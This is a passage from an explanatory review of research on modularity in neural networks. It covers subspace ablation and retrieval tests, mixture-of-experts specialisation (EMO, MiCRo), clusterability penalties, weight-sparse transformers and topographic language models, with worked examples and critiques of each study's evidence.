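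The general linear maps include all the rotations, so a perfect search should never do worse with them. The drop from 0.73 to 0.70 in softplus networks shows that the search is imperfect. The value of 0.47 is the highest that Saha and colleagues found across the subspace sizes and stretching limits they tried. However, if ablation only reduces the network to guessing, the practical maximum of the index is about 0.75 rather than 1, because a random response counts as correct about a fifth of the time and the intact networks were right more than 95% of the time.

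### Retrieval instead of ablation

According to their methods section, Saha and colleagues ablated subspaces only in the recurrent networks. In the vision and language models, they instead tested whether each subspace could retrieve matching images or sentences. Yet they write in their abstract that content and style, like syntax and semantics, dissociate "under subspace ablation".

For the vision models, they rendered each of 100 photographs in 100 artistic styles. An image's content is the scene it shows, and its style includes texture and colour. They found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in the style subspace and in the content subspace. The style ratio in the next table is the rate at which neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style, divided by the rate for neighbours in the content subspace. The content ratio is the equivalent for content, and a ratio of 1 means no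 separation. The results are for Swin-Base, a vision transformer.

| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| General linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

For the language models, the researchers used paraphrases, which preserve meaning, and sentences with the same grammatical pattern but different words. "The cook sliced the bread" and "The dog chased the ball" would match in grammar. The researchers scored how much better each subspace was than the other at finding its own kind of match, with 0 for no advantage and 1 when the other subspace never succeeded.

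In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, permutation gave 0 for both syntax and meaning when the researchers looked only at the nearest match. The general linear map gave 0.95 for syntax and 0.79 for meaning. Subspaces for meaning predicted activity in people's language areas better than subspaces for syntax, but the undivided activations predicted it best.

Retrieval shows that two kinds of information can be read out separately, but not that the model uses them separately. In the experiment on motion and colour, Saha and colleagues used an older method to find one direction that predicted the evidence about motion and another that predicted the evidence about colour. These directions accounted for about 77% and 76% of the variation in the evidence, yet ablating either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The vision and language models could also contain information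 that can be read out separately but isn't used that way.

Saha and colleagues accept that behavioural tests are the next step. They suggest removing a vision model's content subspace and checking whether the model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures. The equivalent for language would be to impair a model's handling of grammar but not of meaning, and then the reverse.

### Can a flexible map create separation?

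A general linear map on a layer of 256 units has 65,536 parameters. A search over that many parameters might find two separate subspaces for any pair of functions, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls.

First, they tried to separate tasks that need the same computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never exceeded 0.06 for such pairs. They then returned to the networks that judged motion and colour:

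| Map in the motion and colour networks | Average index |
|---|---|
| Trained on the correct answers | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same amount of stretching | 0.0009 |
| Trained on shuffled answers | 0.010 |

Neither control came close to the real result in any of the ten networks. The map therefore cannot produce a double dissociation in these networks unless they already contain suitable structure.

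The controls for vision are encouraging but less complete. When the researchers shuffled the style and content labels for Swin-Base, both ratios stayed close to 1. The method also failed to separate the content of digit images from the identity of the digits, as it should, because the exact content determines the digit. Outside the controls, the ResNet family of vision models showed little separation between content and style under any map, so the method does not find separation everywhere.

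But the test with shuffled labels cannot show that training created the separation. An untrained network's activations also depend on an image's colours and textures, so a linear map might recover style from those activations. Saha and colleagues do not report testing an untrained network with the correct labels. That test matters because of the patterns Pochinkov and colleagues found in models with random weights. The ablation tests on the recurrent networks do not have this problem, because an untrained network cannot do the tasks and so has no ability to lose.

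The language results are the least secure because the reported controls do not include a language model. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share words, and they averaged activations over all the words in a sentence, so a subspace could match many paraphrases by vocabulary alone. Running the same test on an untrained language model would show how much of the score could come from shared vocabulary.

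Subspaces could also change how we interpret the pruning experiments. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted whole units, so some of the damage to general text may have occurred because code and text share units, even where they do not share computations. They also tried one change of directions in the attention weights, which made little difference, but they had not chosen those directions to separate code from text. Ablating a subspace trained for that purpose would show whether the remaining damage to general text comes from shared units or from skills needed to write both code and prose.

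## Networks designed or trained to be modular

Researchers who want to study a network one part at a time can build the parts in instead of searching for them after training. Some designs copy the brain's division of labour, and others copy its sparing use of connections. These designs differ greatly in how much they reduce performance and in how well their developers have tested whether the parts do separate jobs.

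### Mixtures of experts

The mixture of experts is the oldest of these designs still in wide use. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired AI, traces the idea to an analogy with brain areas that process different kinds of information. Noam Shazeer and colleagues designed the modern form in 2017 for a more practical purpose, to make very large networks more efficient (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, *RouterInterp*, 2026).

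Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the basic method in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). Several small networks, the experts, receive the same input, and a gating network sets how much each one counts. The experts specialise because training compares each expert's output with the right answer separately. Suppose the right answer is 10, one expert outputs 14 and another outputs 6. If training used only their average, the error would be zero, and each expert would depend on the other to cancel its mistake. When they are compared separately, both are wrong by 4, and the gating network does best by favouring whichever expert is usually closer on inputs of that kind. The favoured expert learns most from those inputs and becomes still better at them.

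In current language models, the experts usually replace the feed-forward part of a transformer block. The router chooses experts separately for each token (a word or piece of a word), and it chooses again in every block. It first gives each expert i a score hᵢ, then converts the scores into probabilities:

gᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

Only the k experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities:

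y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the sum runs over the k chosen experts. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, their probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's, and the other two experts are not run. Such models can use as little as 2% to 15% of their weights for each token.

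Without some correction, routers tend to send nearly everything to a few experts, and the rest learn little. Developers therefore add a load-balancing penalty, such as

L = n Σ fᵢ Pᵢ,

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ is its average probability. With four experts and an even spread, L is 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1. If one expert receives every token with a probability of 1, L is 4.

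### What the experts specialise in

Researchers have mostly failed to confirm the common assumption that each expert in such a model handles one subject, such as medicine or mathematics. "Mixtral of Experts", for example, reports no obvious link between the topic of a text and the experts that processed it.

Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert has several unrelated specialities. They tested this with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept. For each expert, they estimated which features most affect whether the router selects it, and kept the top 20. A language model described each feature in words, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

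If an expert had one coherent domain, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. If the features were a random assortment, they would occupy about

50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) = 16.6 clusters,

because each cluster has a 0.98²⁰ chance of receiving none of them. The actual averages were 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in a smaller model called OLMoE. The experts are therefore somewhat more coherent than a random assortment, but far from having a single subject.

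Predicting exactly one cluster per expert is strict, since gpt-oss-20b has only 32 experts in each layer to cover 50 clusters. But even if the router divided the clusters perfectly, each expert would have only about 1.6. The random figure is also slightly too high, because it assumes clusters of equal size, and a random assortment would occupy fewer clusters if their sizes differed. The experts may therefore be closer to random than the gap between 11 and 16.6 suggests.

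The researchers also had a language model write a description of each expert based on 45 of its features. Another model then used the description to predict when the router would select that expert. On a scale from 0 to 1, these predictions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Predictions based on lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always predicting that the expert is active would score 0.26. The descriptions therefore help predict the routing but leave much of it unexplained. One expert responded both to instructions for a C or C++ compiler and to herbs and spices.

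### Why experts hold unrelated specialities

Lasy and colleagues give two theoretical reasons for this arrangement. The first is interference. A text about C++ rarely mentions oregano, so an expert can handle both subjects with the same units, through superposition, with little interference. Two neighbouring medical topics often occur together and would interfere more. Conflict between tasks can thus lead a network to divide, as in the simulations of evolution, but here it separates related subjects and leaves unrelated ones together.

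The second reason is the load-balancing penalty. If training calculates this penalty from only a few documents at a time, and they are all medical, the penalty pushes the router to spread medical tokens over every expert, so each expert learns a little medicine and later a little law.

A training experiment in *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) bears on the second reason. It builds on the observation that the tokens in one document usually concern the same subject. The router averages its probabilities over a whole document and picks a pool of experts with the highest averages. It must then choose the experts for every token in the document from this pool. The method uses no subject labels, and different documents can have different pools. The pool size varies randomly during training so that the model learns to work with pools of many sizes.

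Local load balancing would work against these pools by spreading each document's tokens over many experts. The researchers therefore calculated the load-balancing penalty across a much larger set of documents, which lets a medical document use a few experts as long as other documents use the rest.

EMO's developers trained it and a standard mixture of experts on the same trillion tokens. Each model had 128 experts per layer and used eight for each token. The developers then deleted all but the experts most relevant to a subject.

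| Share of experts kept | Average points lost by EMO | Average points lost by the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 | About 10 |
| 12.5% | About 3 | About 15 |

With all its experts, EMO scored between 0.8 and 1.9 points lower than the standard model on four sets of benchmarks and 0.4 points higher on the fifth. Wang and colleagues describe this as matching the standard model, though it looks like a small loss in performance.

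The two models also grouped tokens differently, according to The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance with just 12.5 percent*. In the standard model, tokens that used similar experts shared a word type, such as preposition or article. In EMO, they shared a subject, such as health or US politics.

Wang and colleagues list the local form of load balancing only among the outdated features of OLMoE, so the standard model also seems to have used the wider form. If so, wider balancing alone does not give experts coherent subjects, and the coherence came mainly from the shared pools.

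EMO's results still don't show that any expert handles only one subject. Keeping a quarter of the experts tests whether they are enough for mathematics, but doesn't test whether they are also used for history. Lasy and colleagues make the same point about earlier work in which researchers deleted half of a model's experts and preserved most of its ability to write code. A stricter test would delete the experts for one subject and measure the effect on the others.

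EMO's parts are also not fully interchangeable. The Decoder reports that when the researchers retrained a set of 32 experts and put it back into the full model, the full model improved but did not perform as well as the retrained set on its own.

### Experts modelled on brain networks

EMO's developers let the data determine the division of labour. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, took it from neuroscience instead. Their model, MiCRo, has four experts in every layer, each named after the role of a brain network:

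| Expert | Corresponding brain network | Intended role |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Language network | Processing words and sentences |
| Logic | Multiple-demand network | Mathematics and other demanding problems |
| Social | Theory-of-mind network | Reasoning about beliefs and intentions |
| World | Default network | General knowledge, and linking events over long passages |

The researchers began with an existing language model and made four copies of each transformer block, including attention, to serve as experts. They trained the resulting model in three stages. First, they prepared 3,055 worked answers to reasoning problems and had GPT-4o assign each sentence to one of the four experts. Each expert learned to predict the tokens in the sentences assigned to it. They then froze the experts and trained the router on the same answers. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary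 examples of instructions and responses, without telling it which expert to use.

The division largely survived this last stage, even though the stage made up most of the training. The router sent arithmetic mainly to the logic expert and social situations to the social expert. On 1,000 short sentences, its preference for the social expert correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much the sentences concerned mental states.

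Ablation gave stronger evidence. Removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. Removing the language expert lowered scores on every benchmark. On broader sets of questions, some subjects depended on a single expert and others on several.

The researchers also applied the localisers from their earlier work. The contrast between hard and easy sums mostly picked out units in the logic expert. The language localiser tended to pick out units in the language expert in early layers, but in the world expert in later ones. The theory-of-mind localiser was less successful at finding the social expert, though it did better in the larger model. It used only ten pairs of stories, compared with 240 pairs of stimuli for language, which may partly explain its weaker results.

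MiCRo performed as well as or better than a similar mixture whose experts had no assigned roles. With a base model of 1 billion weights, its advantage on reasoning benchmarks was clear, but with 3 billion weights it was significant only on some of them. The router uses one expert per token, which keeps computation close to that of the original model, but the four copies of every block take up about four times as much memory. The researchers have not tested the design on a base model with more than 3 billion weights.

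These results are good evidence that a small amount of labelled training can give experts lasting and useful roles. They are not independent evidence that language models naturally divide as the brain does, because the researchers supplied the division. They also do not show that the brain's division is better than another, because the comparison models had either no experts or experts without assigned roles. A fair test would give the experts four other roles, such as law, medicine, history and programming, and train them the same way.

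MiCRo's experts aren't encapsulated in Fodor's sense either. An expert processing one token can use attention to read all the earlier tokens, including those that other experts processed. That makes it harder to study an expert in isolation, because its input already contains results from the other experts.

### Brain-inspired modular training

Other researchers start with an ordinary network and change the training objective, as Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark did in 2023 with brain-inspired modular training. They gave every unit a position in space and penalized each connection by its length times the size of its weight, which is nearly the same loss as for spatially embedded recurrent networks. The main addition is that training sometimes swaps the positions of two units in a layer if this shortens the wiring. The swap does not change the network's output, but it lets a unit that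 started far from the units it works best with move closer to them.

On small problems, the results were easy to see in a diagram. When a formula's outputs depended on separate inputs, for example, the network split into separate pieces. Such a split is close to proof of functional modularity, because disconnected pieces cannot affect each other, but most useful tasks don't divide so neatly.

In *Growing Brains* (2023), Liu, Mikail Khona, Ila Fiete and Tegmark applied the method to recurrent networks that learned a set of cognitive tasks. Units with similar functions became neighbours and connected strongly to one another, so structural and functional clusters appeared together. Jatin Nainani (2024) evaluated the method with an automated search for circuits and reported that the circuits were sparser and better, and that the search found them faster. None of this work involved networks on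 the scale of a modern language model.

### Penalising links between clusters

A distance penalty leaves the network to form its own groups. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, instead chose the groups in advance and rewarded training for keeping connections inside them. They divided the units on each side of a layer into equal clusters and calculated

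C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

If a layer has two connections inside clusters, with weights of 3 and 2, and two between clusters, each with a weight of 1, C is (3² + 2²)/(3² + 2² + 1² + 1²) = 13/15, or about 0.87. A completely separated layer has a C of 1, and random weights with k equal clusters give a C of about 1/k. Training minimises the prediction error minus λC.

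Ordinary training produced little separation. For the best two clusters found in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, C was only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random weights. With the new loss, a small transformer learned modular addition perfectly, and its layers became completely separated.

Clusters can exchange a lot of information even when C is high, because training can raise C by replacing a few strong links with many weak ones. Suppose ten units in one cluster carry the same signal. Ten connections of weight 0.1 can together deliver as much of it to another cluster as one connection of weight 1, but their squared weights add up to only 0.1, compared with 1 for the single connection.

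The researchers' ablations are more convincing than C for this reason. In the photograph network, they switched off one cluster at a time, then all but one. One cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for recognising trucks. They also used an automated method to remove the connections that did not help to recognise each kind of object. The circuits that remained in an ordinary network had on average 61% more weights than those in the modular network.

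The evidence is weaker for language. When the researchers trained GPT-2 further with the penalty, most of its correct predictions needed only one or two of the four clusters, whereas many needed three or four without the penalty. The clusters became more independent, but this does not show that any of them handled a recognisable part of language. The researchers also found that the matrices leading into the feed-forward units could usually become more modular than those leading out, without hurting performance. A network can therefore keep its clusters separate at one step and mix them at the next.

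In principle, separating a layer into clusters reduces what the network can express, although performance did not suffer in these experiments. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that a layer has for features in superposition grows exponentially with its number of units. Suppose it doubles with every ten units. A layer of 40 units then has 2⁴ = 16 directions, while four separate clusters of ten have two each, for a total of eight. This also leaves an analyst with fewer features to search for.

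### Competition between modules

In Rossigneux and Haroun's 2026 experiment with 100 categories of photograph, concentrating weights inside groups was not enough, and competition between the groups worked better. This is a reason not to generalise from the results for deer and trucks. The two studies used different data and penalties, so the number of categories may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

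Competition also makes the experts in the 1991 design differ from one another. A penalty on links reduces communication between groups, but two separated groups can still learn the same thing. When groups compete for an input, the winner learns most from it, so the groups tend to become different.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave each unit very few connections instead of imposing groups. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Connections are scarce, as in a brain, but the method does not penalize longer connections more than shorter ones.

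The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each one, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (models without the limit on connections) that predicted code equally well.

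The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe in full. One unit detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another records whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the current position, so the model predicts the matching mark. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

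Another circuit determines whether a Python list contains another list, and so whether it should end with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 20 tokens also give 0.1, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. The researchers predicted this mistake, and it occurred even when they tested the whole model instead of just the circuit. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

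In ablation tests, the circuits could do the tasks on their own, and removing them severely harmed the model's performance on those tasks. But using average activations and searching for a small circuit might still create a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a forum post, reports replicating the main results and finding evidence that the circuits do not reflect the models' true computations. The correct prediction about long lists is good evidence against this concern for the bracket circuit, but it provides little evidence about circuits that nobody has tested this way.

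A part may also have roles beyond the one it plays in a narrow task. Gao and colleagues checked the parts of the quotation-mark circuit on the full range of training text and found that some, but not all, had a single meaning. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a later conference paper, tests whether each weight can be understood across all the training data.

Weight sparsity is the least efficient of these designs. Gao and colleagues call their sparse models extremely inefficient to train and use, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Larger models had a better trade-off between ability and circuit size, but the researchers could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They have therefore begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations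 between the two, so that an analyst could study the sparse model to learn about the dense one. The results are preliminary and depend on accurate translation.

### Topographic models

Topographic models copy the brain's layout. Neighbouring neurons in the cortex often respond to similar things, while the units in an ordinary layer have no neighbours. In TopoLM, which Neil Rathi, Johannes Mehrer and colleagues presented in 2025, each unit has a place on a two-dimensional sheet. Training adds a spatial penalty to the usual error in predicting the next token:

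spatial penalty = ½ (1 − r)

The value r is the correlation, across pairs of units, between how similarly the two units respond and how close together they are. If closer units always respond more alike, r approaches 1 and the penalty approaches 0. If position is unrelated to response, r is 0 and the penalty is ½.

Units that responded selectively to language formed patches on the sheet, as did units that responded more strongly to nouns or verbs. Rathi and colleagues compare these patches with those found in the cortex. The model is evidence that a simple rule favouring similarity between neighbouring units can produce a brain-like map without separate instructions for each patch.

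However, a map of this kind is not evidence of functional modularity. A unit's position plays no part in calculating the model's output, so rearranging an ordinary trained network's units on a sheet to put similar ones side by side would make it seem to develop regions without changing its behaviour. Unlike this rearrangement, TopoLM's penalty influences the weights. To find out whether that made functions more separate, researchers would need to ablate the verb patch, check whether the model gets worse at handling verbs but not nouns, and compare the result with ablating the same number of verb-preferring units in a model trained without the penalty.

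### Accuracy, ablation and circuit size

The designs with the best evidence about function are those whose developers removed or isolated the parts.

| Design | Performance compared with an ordinary version | Effect of removing or isolating parts | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO, by Wang and colleagues | Slightly lower on four of five sets of benchmarks | A quarter of the experts nearly suffice for a subject | No comparison |
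| MiCRo, by AlKhamissi and colleagues | Equal or better | Removing the logic expert harms mathematics | No comparison |
| Clusterability penalty, by Golechha and colleagues | No loss on the tasks tested | Some clusters are necessary and sufficient for one kind of object | About 38% smaller |
| Weight sparsity, by Gao and colleagues | Much less efficient | Circuits are necessary and sufficient for simple tasks | About 16 times smaller |

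The figures for circuit size are not comparable because Golechha and colleagues measured the share of weights needed to recognise a kind of object in photographs, while Gao and colleagues counted the connections needed for simple choices in Python. Gao and colleagues also compared sparse and dense models that predicted code equally well, so the sixteenfold reduction does not account for the extra computation needed to train a sparse model to that level.

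Smaller circuits are easier to understand, but they aren't necessarily separate. Suppose two tasks each need 20 connections in a network of a million. If they use the same 20, both circuits are tiny, but damaging one also damages the other. Gao and colleagues infer from the small size of their circuits that the model uses separate circuits for its tasks. A direct test would be to remove the circuit for quotation marks and check whether the model can still count brackets, then do the reverse.
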